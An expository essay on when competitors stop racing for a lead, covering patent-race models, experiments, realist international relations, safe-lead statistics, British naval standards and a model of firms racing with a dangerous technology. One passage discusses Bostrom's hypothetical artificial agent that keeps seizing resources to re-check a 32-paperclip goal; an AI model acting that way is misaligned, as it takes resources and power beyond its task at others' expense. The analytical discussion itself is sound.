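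A follower may stay in a patent race if it can overtake the leader. In Fudenberg and colleagues' second model, a firm must make a preliminary discovery before it can work toward the patent. The follower may make that discovery first and take the lead, and the former leader may then drop out. Depending on the costs and the chances of success, the follower may give up immediately, compete for a limited time, or keep going unless the leader finishes the first stage early enough. Delays in learning what a rival is doing can also keep the follower in the race, because it can catch up before the leader reacts. As the delay approaches zero, the smallest lead again becomes decisive. In the models where overtaking is possible, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and the follower drops out once the gap is wide enough.

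Some followers gamble before they drop out. In Chang Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), each contestant can choose between steady progress and a risky move that may throw it forward or set it back. A follower takes the risk however poor the average return, because steady progress would leave it behind, and it drops out once the gap is too large. The leader usually chooses steady progress if the risky move has a worse average return. If the risky move's average return is somewhat better, but not enough to justify the risk on its own, the leader takes the risk only to force out a follower that is close to quitting.

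In all these models, the follower quits because it expects to spend more on the race than it would gain from it. A firm ordered to be first at any expense would stay in as long as it had any chance of winning. The leader could then no longer ease off, as it could when a discouraged rival quit.

### Why a leader may press on

A leader may keep investing after it gets ahead. Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, studied two firms that innovate repeatedly in a contest with no final patent. Their position is the number of innovations by which one leads the other, and it depends on both effort and chance. He found that firms invest in two situations. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to secure a durable lead. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from securing a durable one. Competition therefore isn't always most intense when the firms are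 closest.

Liu, Mian and Sufi (2019), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, illustrate the leader's reasoning with a smaller model, in which two firms can be level, one step apart or two steps apart. Level firms earn ½ each. A leader earns 1 and its follower nothing, whether the gap is one step or two. A follower who is one step behind can still draw level, but a two-step gap is permanent. The second step therefore secures the leader's profit without raising it.

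Solving their equations at an interest rate of 10% gives the following values for a firm in each position, counting all its expected future profits and costs:

| Position | Value of the firm | Gain from one more step |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead for good | 10 | none |
| One step ahead | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Level | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| One step behind | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Two steps behind for good | 0 | none |

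In this model, a firm's investment equals its gain from one more step. The leader gains more from a step, so it invests nearly twice as much as the follower. The follower gains less because drawing level would put it in expensive competition with an equal, which the leader invests partly to avoid. At an interest rate of 5%, future profits count for more, and investment rises to about 7.6 for the leader and 3.8 for the follower. Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two grows without limit as the interest rate approaches zero. A patient leader may therefore seem to want an ever-larger lead, even though it will stop investing as soon as its lead is permanent.

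*A Theory of Rivalry* (1989), a paper Eric Rasmusen abandoned because so many others were publishing on the subject, reached a similar result. In his model, rivals try hardest when they are level, and a leader works harder than a follower in every period except the last. In the last period they work equally hard, because there is no later fight to avoid and the leader is defending exactly what the follower is trying to take. An end date on a target can therefore change how hard a leader works, even if it doesn't change what it takes to be first.

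All these leaders want profit rather than rank, but a rank target that covers a long period can produce the same behavior. A firm told to be first for the next twenty years has reason to widen a narrow lead now if that will make its rival give up. The firm then wants the wider lead only as a safety margin for staying first.

### Whether leaders slow down

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested some of these predictions in a laboratory in Montreal. Each of 94 people played ten races, with a new random opponent every time, for a total of 470 races. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, and players who reached it together with equal points shared the prize. In each round, both players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. Each player gained points equal to their own effort, plus one point from the other's research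 if both invested. Players could see each other's scores and past choices. They started level in some races and two or four points apart in others.

In theory, a two-point lead should decide the race. If two players start level at zero, both should choose high effort for six rounds, spend 4.8 each and share the prize, which leaves each with 5.2. If one starts two points ahead, the other should give up, and the leader should take fourteen rounds at low effort to reach 16 points and keep 17.2. The leader should choose low effort because each point then costs 0.2, compared with 0.4 at high effort.

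On average, players tried hardest when level and least when behind. In the long races, which started near zero, average effort was 1.65 for level players, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. In the short races, which started with at least one player at 8 points, it was 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96 respectively. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, but a two-point lead wasn't enough to make most players relax.

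| Gap in points | Leaders choosing high effort | Leaders choosing low effort | Followers choosing high effort | Followers choosing no effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 24% | 61% | 21% |
| 3 | 44% | 53% | 47% | 33% |
| 4 | 51% | 45% | 31% | 53% |

Kassab and Xie think that followers at a gap of two were trying to catch up and leaders were trying to secure their position. At gaps of five or more, players usually did what the theory predicted, with followers giving up in about 94% of their choices and leaders coasting in about 72%. Players also followed the theory more closely in the second half of the sessions, so some of the early effort probably came from inexperience.

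These leaders were competing for a rank, since only the first to finish won the whole prize, but they also paid for their effort out of their own earnings. Someone who cared only about finishing first would have chosen high effort for as long as the follower had any chance. Many leaders eased off, which shows that cost mattered to them. The experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved if ordered to win whatever the cost to themselves, or whether leaders who kept choosing high effort at a gap of four were being cautious, making mistakes or enjoying the contest.

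Other experiments suggest that enjoyment of beating a rival isn't the main reason. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (2010), Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo had people play races with several prizes and no fixed end. Most versions of the game tended toward entrenched leadership, where one player stays ahead and total research falls. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (2008), adds that players invested most when they were close to each other, and that concern about rivalry explained little of this. The researchers could explain the pattern by assuming that players pursued their payoffs but sometimes made errors. The evidence on leaders is less consistent. Kassab and Xie report that Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment found that leaders didn't invest more than followers.

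*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that varied the payoff for being level with a rival. A player who was ahead always received a monopoly profit, and one who was behind received nothing. Level players split the whole monopoly profit, split half of it, or received nothing, depending on the version. When being level paid less, level players invested more in getting ahead, and players who were behind invested less in catching up. First place was the same rank throughout, so the difference in effort must have come from the money attached to each position. A firm that pays its managers only for being first may likewise push near-equals to compete harder and laggards to give up.

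Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, examined American companies' accounts from 1962 to 2018. They sorted the companies into 49 industries and defined the leader in each as the company with the largest market share. They then followed the leaders in the ten industries that spent the most on research relative to sales, using data from both before and after each company took the lead. Research spending rose with market share up to a point, then fell as market share increased further. Among companies already in the lead, research spending also rose and then fell with the number of years they had led.

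The coefficients imply that research effort peaks at a market share of about 66% and at about 21 years of leadership. Piazza and Zheng describe it as falling once a company has a clear lead, such as a share above 50% or at least ten years in first place. The exact turning points matter less than the shape, which a quadratic curve can only approximate.

They explain the decline by assuming that followers find it more costly to innovate the further behind they are. One of their examples is James Watt's steam engine. Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769, and while the patent lasted, other inventors improved the engine but couldn't bring their versions to market because each one used his condenser. In Piazza and Zheng's model, a leader who is one step ahead may innovate to extend its lead. Once it is two steps ahead, its followers stop trying to innovate, and the leader stops too. As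 in Liu and colleagues' example, the leader invests to end the race rather than to get as far ahead as possible.

The company data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. A leader's research spending may fall because its products have matured, or because it now protects its position by advertising or buying smaller rivals, which wouldn't be counted as research. The accounts also don't show whether a company was aiming for a rank, a market share or simply profit. But if many of these leaders had wanted the widest possible lead in technology at any cost, their research spending should have kept rising for as long as they could afford it.

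## Uncertainty about future standing and how large a lead is enough

In Liu, Mian and Sufi's model, a firm two steps ahead stops investing because it knows its lead is permanent. Real leaders have to guess whether their lead will last. If a firm wants only to stay first, whether any lead is large enough depends on what the firm is unsure about and how sure it wants to be.

### What a leader may not know

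A may be unsure whether it is first now. Suppose it estimates its market share from a survey with a standard error of 2 percentage points. To be about 95% confident that it holds more than half the market, A needs an estimate of at least 53.3%. If it averages four such surveys, 51.6% is enough. A can remove most of this doubt by measuring better, without taking customers from B.

A may also be unsure what B intends and how much B has in reserve. B spends 100 today but might have the cash to spend 150 or 300. A can study B's accounts and hiring, though B may conceal or change its plans. If A knows the most that B could spend, it can ignore B's intentions, as it did when it raised its spending to 225.

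Neither firm knows about shocks that haven't happened yet, such as a product recall, an invention or a war. Better surveys and spies do little to help predict them. The longer A wants to stay first, the more of these shocks it will face.

### Hobbes on keeping what one has

Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, attributed to everyone a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He argued that even someone who could be content with moderate power can't be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more. He allowed that some people have other motives, because they hope for more pleasure than they have had or can't be content with moderate power. Kings, who already rank first, go on securing their power by laws at home and wars abroad.

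Hobbes's moderate man would pass the frozen-rival test, because he would stop if his present means were safe. But Hobbes's argument needs a further step, because even if a person's present power isn't enough to make him safe, some larger amount might be.

In a later chapter, Hobbes gives a reason to doubt this. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by allying with others in the same danger. A lead protects against alliances much better than against plots. Suppose A spends 100, C spends 60 and D spends 50. A is first until C and D merge and spend 110. If A outspends all its rivals combined, no merger among them can overtake it, so a finite lead is enough against alliances. But a firm with 90% of the market may be as exposed to sabotage as a firm with 55%, so it has reason to look for protection other than a larger lead. Hobbes's own solution was a sovereign strong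 enough to keep everyone at peace.

Hobbes also thought that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others who would gladly stay within modest bounds then have to expand too, because they can't survive for long by defence alone. A few people who want the largest possible lead, or even the suspicion that such people exist, can therefore make everyone else act as if they wanted it too.

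### States that cannot tell how much is enough

The political scientist John Mearsheimer made a similar argument about states in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). In a 2006 interview, *Conversations in International Relations*, he listed five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all great powers have some offensive military capability, states can never be certain of one another's intentions, states seek to survive, and great powers are strategic calculators. He concluded that a great power has reason to pursue hegemony, that is, to become the only great power in its system. Political scientists call this position offensive realism.

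Kenneth Waltz, Mearsheimer's main opponent, thought that states should seek only an "appropriate" amount of power. *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder, 2002) reports that Mearsheimer found this unpersuasive because states have difficulty estimating the appropriate amount, and because an amount that is enough today may not be enough later. In his view, states therefore want a surplus to cover miscalculations and surprises, and the best way to get one is to achieve hegemony now.

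Even so, according to the introduction to *Tragizm polityki mocarstw*, the Polish edition of Mearsheimer's book, a hegemon that wants to keep its advantage over its rivals is perhaps the only great power content with the existing distribution of power. Snyder writes that hegemons are "still not satisfied", because they try to prevent other hegemons from arising in nearby regions. Both descriptions can be true if a hegemon has all the power it wants in its own region but has to work to keep it, as A has to replace the goodwill it loses each year. Since Mearsheimer thinks global hegemony is virtually impossible without clear nuclear superiority, a regional hegemon always has other regions to watch for rivals.

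Waltz and the other defensive realists think that states can stop seeking power much earlier, partly because gaining it uses resources they could put to other uses. Snyder roughly defines security as the probability that nobody will challenge a state's core interests over some reasonable time. A state should seek more power only while the rise in that probability is worth more than anything else it could do with the same resources. Defensive realists expect the returns to diminish until the state stops, well short of hegemony. Mearsheimer accepts that states weigh what they would give up for more power, but he expects a state with a marked advantage to behave more aggressively, because it has both the means and the incentive. Snyder concludes that aggression doesn't follow from Mearsheimer's five assumptions alone, but also requires an unstated one, that states value security very highly.

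Another reason is that a larger lead may make a state less safe. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), quotes Waltz's observation that too little strength may invite an attack, while too much may prompt other states to arm and join forces. Fiammenghi extends this to a curve with three parts. At first, more power makes a state safer, because it can deter rivals and recruit allies. Beyond a certain point, more power makes it less safe, because allies defect and opponents mobilize. If the state becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat, the others give up and side with it, and its security rises again. A state near the first peak should stop gaining power, but one already past it might be safer pressing on than staying where it is. Waltz and Mearsheimer could both be right about states at different points on the curve.

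The historical record suggests that it is difficult for a state to get through the dangerous stage before hegemony. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book, counts four failed bids for hegemony, by Napoleonic France, Wilhelmine Germany, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The United States, in its own hemisphere, is the only modern success. The review also notes that Britain left the European continent after the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, although it already had armies there. Mearsheimer explains this by the difficulty of conquering across water. The reviewer thinks it fits defensive realism better, because Britain felt safe enough to go home once the threat was gone. Mearsheimer replies in *Conversations in International Relations* that imperial Germany, imperial Japan and Nazi Germany did try to dominate their regions, which Waltz's theory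 wouldn't expect. These attempts are evidence of how states behave, but they don't show that seeking dominance made those states safer.

Critics who start from economics object that Mearsheimer confuses uncertain intentions with unknowable ones. An entrepreneur is never certain what customers will buy, but she can guess well enough to make a profit. Mearsheimer assumes that states think strategically, so they have to predict how others will react, and they couldn't do that if they knew nothing of others' preferences. Uncertainty forces states to prepare for the worst only if safety matters more to them than anything else they could spend money on. These critics doubt that safety matters that much to them. Firms often give up their independence when a merger pays better, and the leaders who start wars seldom bear most of the losses themselves.

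The objection holds against the claim that uncertainty alone makes every state seek all the power it can get. But a careful leader still wants some margin, and its size depends on quantities we can specify.

### A lead that changes at random

Clauset, Kogan and Redner (2015), in *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports*, treated the difference between two teams' scores as a random walk, which moves up or down by chance. If the teams are equally strong, a lead of *L* survives a further time *τ* without ever falling to zero with probability

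erf(*L*/√(4*Dτ*)).

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 toward 1, and *D* measures how quickly chance spreads the scores. If the change over one year has standard deviation *σ*, then 4*D* equals 2*σ*², and the formula gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies within *L*/(*σ*√*τ*) standard deviations of its average.

Suppose A's lead over B changes with a yearly standard deviation of 5 percentage points and no trend. A 10-point lead is two standard deviations of one year's change, so A has about a 95% chance of staying ahead throughout the year. Over four years the standard deviation doubles to 10 points, and the chance of staying ahead throughout falls to 68%. Over ten years it falls to 47%.

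The chance of losing the lead at some point is twice the chance of being behind at the end. Once the lead has fallen to zero, A is equally likely to finish ahead or behind. So A is as likely to lose the lead and regain it as to lose it and finish behind. With a 10-point lead, A has a 2.3% chance of being behind after one year and a 4.6% chance of losing its lead at some point during that year.

Turning the formula round gives the lead A needs now, in percentage points, to stay ahead throughout.

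| Period | 90% probability | 95% probability | 99% probability | 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8.2 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Four years | 16.4 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 32.9 |
| Ten years | 26.0 | 31.0 | 40.7 | 52.0 |

Every lead in the table is finite, so a firm with a rank target, a fixed period and a fixed level of confidence can work out the lead it needs, reach it and stop. If B spends 100, A can get the leads in the 95% column by spending about 122, 149 and 190. A period four times as long requires only twice the lead, and raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires a lead about two thirds larger.

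The required lead is smaller if A can respond along the way. A firm that restores its lead at the start of every year needs only about 14 points, instead of 31, to have a 95% chance of staying first for ten years. It may have to spend more later, but its initial lead doesn't have to cover ten years of bad luck. A firm also needs a smaller lead if its target covers only the final date. A 26-point lead gives it a 95% chance of being first at the end of the tenth year.

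### Margins without a limit

Now suppose A wants the highest possible probability of staying first for ten years. A lead of 31 points gives it a 95% chance, 36 points 97.7%, 41 points 99.1% and 46 points 99.6%. Each addition raises the probability by less than the one before, but a wider lead is always safer. If A cares about nothing else, it will keep widening its lead for as long as it can, just as it would if its target were the greatest possible lead.

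If each point of lead has a cost, A again has a reason to stop at some finite lead. Suppose staying first for ten years is worth 1,000 to A and each point of lead costs 2, so five more points cost 10. Going from a lead of 31 points to 36 is worth 27 and going from 36 to 41 is worth 13, but going from 41 to 46 is worth only 6. A therefore does best with a lead of about 40 points. If staying first were worth a million, A would do best with about 71 points. Even a leader that values security very highly, as Snyder finds in Mearsheimer's theory, would choose a finite margin as long as it gave any weight to the cost.

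If A's lead has no trend, random changes will eventually wipe it out, however large it is, so no lead gives A even a 95% chance of staying first forever. A lead that tends to grow can last forever. Clauset and colleagues also give a formula for teams of unequal strength, which implies that a lead of about 37 points has a 95% chance of lasting forever if it grows by an average of one point a year. This applies only to a lead that can keep growing, such as one counted in units sold, because a lead in market share can't exceed 100 points.

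Clauset and colleagues tested their formula on about 40,000 games in four sports. In basketball, it implies that a 10-point lead is 90% safe with just under eight minutes left. It never overestimated the safety of a basketball lead by more than 6.2 percentage points, and it was also accurate for ice hockey. In American football, small leads were much safer than the formula predicts, especially in college games, possibly because the teams were often badly mismatched. A market leader that is better than its rivals may also need a smaller lead than the table suggests.

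Markets also have larger shocks than basketball games, where a single score is worth only a few points. If there is a 1% chance each year of an invention that makes A's products worthless, A has at most about a 90% chance of staying first for ten years, whatever its lead. A manager told to raise that chance to 95% can't do it by adding share. A manager who doesn't see this may keep buying share, although each extra point of share does almost nothing to improve A's chance of staying first.

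### Being more certain of having succeeded

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a wish for certainty can also keep an agent with a finite goal working forever, even if it has no rivals. He imagined an artificial agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might use more resources to check again and again that all 32 meet the specification. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake, and each check catches nine mistakes out of ten. The chance of a mistake falls to about 0.1% after one clean check and 0.01% after two, but it never reaches zero. If checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring the means to check.

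Thirty-two paperclips would fulfil the agent's goal, but the agent never stops because it maximizes the probability that the goal is met, and that probability can't reach 1. The same is true of a firm that has met its 60% market-share target and keeps paying to audit its share.

One reply is that people don't behave like this because they have other uses for their time. If success is worth 1,000 and each check takes time worth 0.5, the first check is worth about 9, the second about 0.9 and the third about 0.09, so an agent that accounts for its time stops after two. The reply is correct, but it depends on the value of that time, which Bostrom assumed away. It also weakens as resources become easier to acquire, because a very small gain can then justify acquiring a lot of them.

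A deadline removes the reason to keep checking once it has passed, because checking is useful only while the agent can still correct a mistake. An agent that has to deliver 32 paperclips by noon can't improve the result at one o'clock. An instruction to deliver them "as soon as possible" doesn't have this effect, because the agent can deliver them quickly and then keep checking that it has done so. But a deadline doesn't limit what the agent does beforehand. A firm told to maximize its probability of being first on 31 December may take every customer it can until that day.

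Another reply is that seizing resources creates its own risks. If an agent has to make 32 paperclips every year, people who object to losing their resources may stop it from making next year's. The risk of provoking them could easily be greater than the risk of having miscounted. Like Waltz's point about excessive strength, this reply applies only to an agent that others can still resist.

Setting the required confidence in advance is simpler. An agent told to be 99% sure of having made 32 paperclips, and to give no credit for greater certainty, can stop after the first check that finds no problem.

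### One party's margin is another's shortfall

A safety margin for one firm reduces the safety of another. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described how states that try to escape the power of others acquire more power themselves, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. He called this the security dilemma. In the usual version, as Snyder explains, each state wants only to keep what it has.

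Two firms with modest share targets can get into the same trouble. Suppose A and B each want a 95% chance of never falling below 40% of a two-firm market. The targets add up to 80%, so both firms could easily meet them. If the lead has a yearly standard deviation of 5 points, each firm's share has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, because every customer A gains is one that B loses. The formula for a lead also gives the distance a firm must keep above its minimum.

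| Period | Margin above 40% | Share each firm wants now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.9 | 44.9% | 89.8% |
| Four years | 9.8 | 49.8% | 99.6% |
| Ten years | 15.5 | 55.5% | 111.0% |

If the firms plan four years ahead, both can be as safe as they want to be, with almost nothing to spare. If they plan ten years ahead, caution leads each to want more than half the market, so they can't both have the safety they want. Their ultimate goals haven't changed, and each would still accept 40% if it could be sure of keeping it. When each raises its spending to restore its margin, their spending grows by about 55% every two moves.

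Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the danger depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether others can tell the two apart. A state that fortifies its border can become safer without threatening its neighbour. Firms may be able to do something similar through long contracts with customers. If these contracts halved the random movement in both firms' shares, the ten-year margin would shrink to about 7.7 points, and each firm would want a 47.7% share, which both could hold at the same time.

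Snyder thinks there is hardly any dilemma in Mearsheimer's world, because all the great powers there want to expand. He adds that they expand by taking territory, which harms others directly, while building weapons only prepares for possible harm. Gaining market share as a safety margin is like taking territory. If A goes from 60% to 69% in case B grows, B immediately loses nine points, whatever A's reasons. If A instead kept the money it would spend on gaining share as a reserve, B would have reason to worry but would still have its customers.

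### How large a navy Britain needed

Britain spent more than thirty years trying to decide how large a lead at sea was enough. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 provided £21.5 million for 70 ships, ten of them battleships. The government also adopted the two-power standard, which required the British fleet to be at least as strong as the next two combined. The next two were those of France and Russia, which became allies within five years. The National Interest observes that major sea powers sought a margin over any possible challenger, and sometimes over all of them together. The two-power standard was a compromise between these aims. It protected Britain against the kind of confederacy Hobbes described, as long as the confederacy had no more than two members.

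The standard had no fixed number of ships, so Britain's requirement rose whenever either rival built more. France and Russia kept building, and by 1894 Britain was working on another programme, which included nine Majestic-class battleships.

Two shocks then moved Britain's lead in opposite directions. Russia lost most of its battleships in its war with Japan in 1904 and 1905, which widened the lead with no effort by Britain. In December 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried many more heavy guns. Navies began to measure their strength by the number of battleships and battlecruisers they had of this new type, called "dreadnoughts". The large lead in older ships that Britain had built up since 1889 lost much of its value, and Germany could now compete on much more nearly equal terms.

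In 1908 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told Parliament that the two-power standard meant a 10% superiority over the next two navies combined in capital ships, the largest warships. This added a margin to a standard that already required Britain to match two navies at once. The following year ministers warned that Germany might be building faster than it admitted and could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty wanted to begin six new ships that year, and other ministers wanted four. After a public campaign, the government ordered eight. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Britain had ordered some of its ships to counter German ones that were never built, because it didn't know enough about what German shipyards were doing.

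The German navy's head, Alfred von Tirpitz, didn't expect to outbuild the Royal Navy, but he designed his fleet to be strong enough that Britain, even if it won a battle, would lose too many ships to be safe from France and Russia. Britain reduced this risk partly by settling its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Once it no longer expected to fight them, it could keep most of its fleet near Germany, and the two-power standard mattered less.

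In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would have 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany under Germany's existing building law, and would build two more for every one that Germany added beyond it. The two-for-one rule was meant to discourage Germany from adding ships. For example, with 10 German dreadnoughts and 16 British ones, Germany would have 38.5% of the total. If Germany then added five and Britain added ten, Germany's share would fall to 36.6%.

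Tirpitz had wanted two German ships for every three British ones, while Britain's standard required 1.6 times as many ships as Germany had. The product of the two ratios, two thirds and 1.6, is about 1.07. Because this is above 1, neither country could have stopped building while both insisted on their standards. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a committee of the German parliament that he could accept 10 German ships to 16 British, which made the product exactly 1 and allowed both standards to be met. Germany was also spending more on its army by then, so the cost of the naval race may have mattered more than the agreement in numbers.

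When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 completed dreadnoughts, counting one that belonged to Australia. Germany had 17 and the United States had 10. Whether Britain had enough depended on which standard it used.

| Standard | Dreadnoughts required | With 29, Britain was |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the next two navies | 27 | two above |
| 10% above the next two navies | 30 | one short |
| 60% above Germany | 28 | one above |

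All three standards are finite, and Britain was within two ships of each. It never tried to build the largest navy it could afford. But one or two ships determined whether it met the target, and each cost about £2 million.

German crews sank most of their own fleet at Scapa Flow, in Scotland, in June 1919. This removed the German threat to Britain's naval lead, but by then the United States was working on a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers, and Japan was planning eight of each. Britain could no longer afford to match the next two navies, so it now aimed only to be no weaker than the strongest other navy. Britain and the United States could both meet that target by having equal navies.

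The Washington Treaty of February 1922 set long-term limits on the total tonnage of capital ships and named the existing ships that each country could keep.

| Country | Ships it could keep at first | Long-term limit in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 525,000 |
| United States | 18 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 |

Under the old two-power standard, Britain would have needed 840,000 tons of capital ships to match the United States and Japan combined. It accepted 525,000 in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because the treaty also limited what those two countries could build. With a few exceptions, the signatories agreed to begin no new capital ships for ten years, which removed much of the uncertainty about rival fleets that a margin was supposed to cover.

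The hardest bargaining was over Japan's margin. Japanese naval planners thought they needed 70% of American strength to defend themselves, and the United States insisted on 60%. American codebreakers read Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and learned that Japan would accept 60% if it had to. Japan agreed in return for a promise that Britain and the United States wouldn't build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. This made Japan harder to attack, which partly made up for the ships it had given up. Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower figure. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

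## What lets competition come to rest

The Washington Treaty let rival navies stop building capital ships because it bound all of them at once. Firms seldom have such an agreement, and competition law often forbids one, but some stop competing anyway. They may stop because continuing has become too dangerous, because nobody can take their position, or because their managers prefer an easy life.

### Two firms and a shared danger

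*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing the same risky technology. In the 1983 patent-race models, which Fudenberg also worked on, a follower quits because it expects to lose money. In the new model, a firm can profit in second place, but both firms lose everything if the technology causes a disaster.

Each firm improves its technology at a fixed speed until it chooses to stop, after which it can't start again. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it stays level or grows as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends, and each keeps earning from its technology.

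A firm deciding whether to continue development a little longer compares the percentage gain in its future profits with the chance of losing them all. If another month of development would raise profits by 3%, continuing is worthwhile at a 2% risk of disaster but not at a 4% risk.

### The two limits

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the more advanced technology ends up between two levels in every equilibrium. The lower level, which they call a monopolist's stopping point, is where a firm would stop if its rival had never got past the starting point. The upper level is where two equally advanced firms would stop if each assumed that the other would advance no further.

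A frozen rival has a different role here than in the frozen-rival test. In this model, a firm that expects its rival to stay frozen overestimates what it would gain by pressing on. If the danger outweighs even those overestimated gains, it also outweighs the actual gains.

The proof works backwards from the upper level. Suppose the technology has reached that level and B has already stopped. A then faces a frozen rival, so going on no longer pays, and A stops. Now suppose both firms are still active at that level. If A stops, B sees it and stops too, and A's profits are safe. If A goes on, it can't do better than it would against a frozen B, because an active B may advance and cut A's profits, and the danger lasts at least as long. Since going on is worse than stopping even against a frozen B, neither firm goes past the upper level.

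The proof assumes that a firm's percentage gain from its own progress doesn't shrink as its rival advances. The lower limit also follows from this assumption. The last firm to stop has a rival at or beyond the starting point, so it has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The firms can't stop together below that limit, because each would do better by continuing slightly longer.

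The gap between the limits depends on how much a firm profits from being ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide profits by the proportional rule, with exp(*γx*) in place of spending. Here *x* is a firm's technology, measured by the time it has spent developing, and *γ* is the advantage that better technology gives. Solving their equations for three values of *γ* gives the following limits and the chance of a disaster before the technology reaches each one.

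| *γ* | Lower limit | Chance of disaster by then | Upper limit | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 44% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 36% | 4.7 | 94% |

The firms always stop, but a bound on their technology doesn't guarantee safety. When *γ* is 1, there is an equilibrium in which both firms go all the way to the upper limit, and a disaster occurs on the way nearly four times out of five. When *γ* is 2, one firm may choose to stop before the other and stay behind for good, because any delay in stopping would lead its rival to go further and prolong the danger.

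### When a stop goes unnoticed

The upper limit holds only if B sees at once that A has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that B finds out after a random delay. Until then, B improves while A does not, so A's profits shrink and the danger continues.

In one worked example, the balance between profit and danger never changes. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25 a year. Disaster comes after one year on average if development continues, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. If both firms stop now, each is worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race until disaster strikes, each is worth only 1.18 times that profit. A firm that stops while its rival never does is worth 0.74 times its current yearly profit.

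Both firms would therefore gain a great deal by stopping together, but racing forever is still an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 years. That limit seems generous when disaster is about a year away, but it is shorter for more impatient firms, falling to 3 years at a discount rate of 50%. Even when the delay exceeds the limit, racing isn't inevitable, because there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

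If the average delay is below the limit, both firms stop eventually in every equilibrium of this example, but they may not stop promptly. Whichever firm stops first loses ground until the other learns that it has stopped, so each would rather stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition. When the delay is short enough, the firms go past the upper level by an amount that is, on average, at most roughly proportional to the delay.

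### When a rival may never stop

Doubt about what kind of firm a rival is does more than delay to keep competition from coming to rest. Suppose A thinks B may never stop, whatever happens. A firm would behave this way if it wanted the largest possible lead and had no concern for the danger, but not if it wanted only to be first, because once its rival stopped, it could edge ahead and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the probability that a rival is rational, meaning that it weighs profit against danger as described above. Rational firms can stop together at a date they both expect, or one can stop first, hoping the other will follow when it finds out. Trust matters in both cases. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these ranges of trust for the same example.

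| Average delay | Low trust: firms always race forever | Middle trust: they may stop together or race forever | High trust: racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30.1% | above 30.1% |
| 2 years | below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17.4% | above 17.4% |
| 1 year | below 11.1% | no such range | above 11.1% |
| 6 months | below 7.9% | no such range | above 7.9% |

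With low trust, a firm that stops will probably get no response, so no rational firm stops and disaster is certain. With medium trust, each firm does what it expects a rational rival to do. With high trust, a firm does better by stopping even if the other firm is still racing.

Faster news can make it harder for firms to stop racing before it makes it easier. For example, two firms with 8.3% trust can stop together if news takes four years on average to arrive. If it takes one or two years, they always race. At six months, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first.

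The reason is that A can keep racing until it hears that B has stopped. If B never stops, this saves A from being left behind, which is worth 0.44 of a year's profit. With 8.3% trust, there is about a 92% chance that B never stops, so waiting saves A 0.40 on average. But if B has stopped, A prolongs the danger needlessly. With a four-year delay, that mistake costs A 5.9 years' profit, or 0.49 on average, so A does better to stop at once. With a two-year delay, it costs 4.5, or 0.38 on average, so A prefers to wait for confirmation. B reasons in the same way, so neither stops. With a six-month delay, the relevant choice is between stopping first and racing forever. A firm that stops first gains 5.1 if its rival is rational and follows, or 0.42 on average, slightly more than the 0.40 it risks.

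High trust doesn't guarantee that the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove only an upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever. With a six-month delay, the bound is 90% at 8.3% trust and below 1% at 50% trust.

### What makes these firms stop

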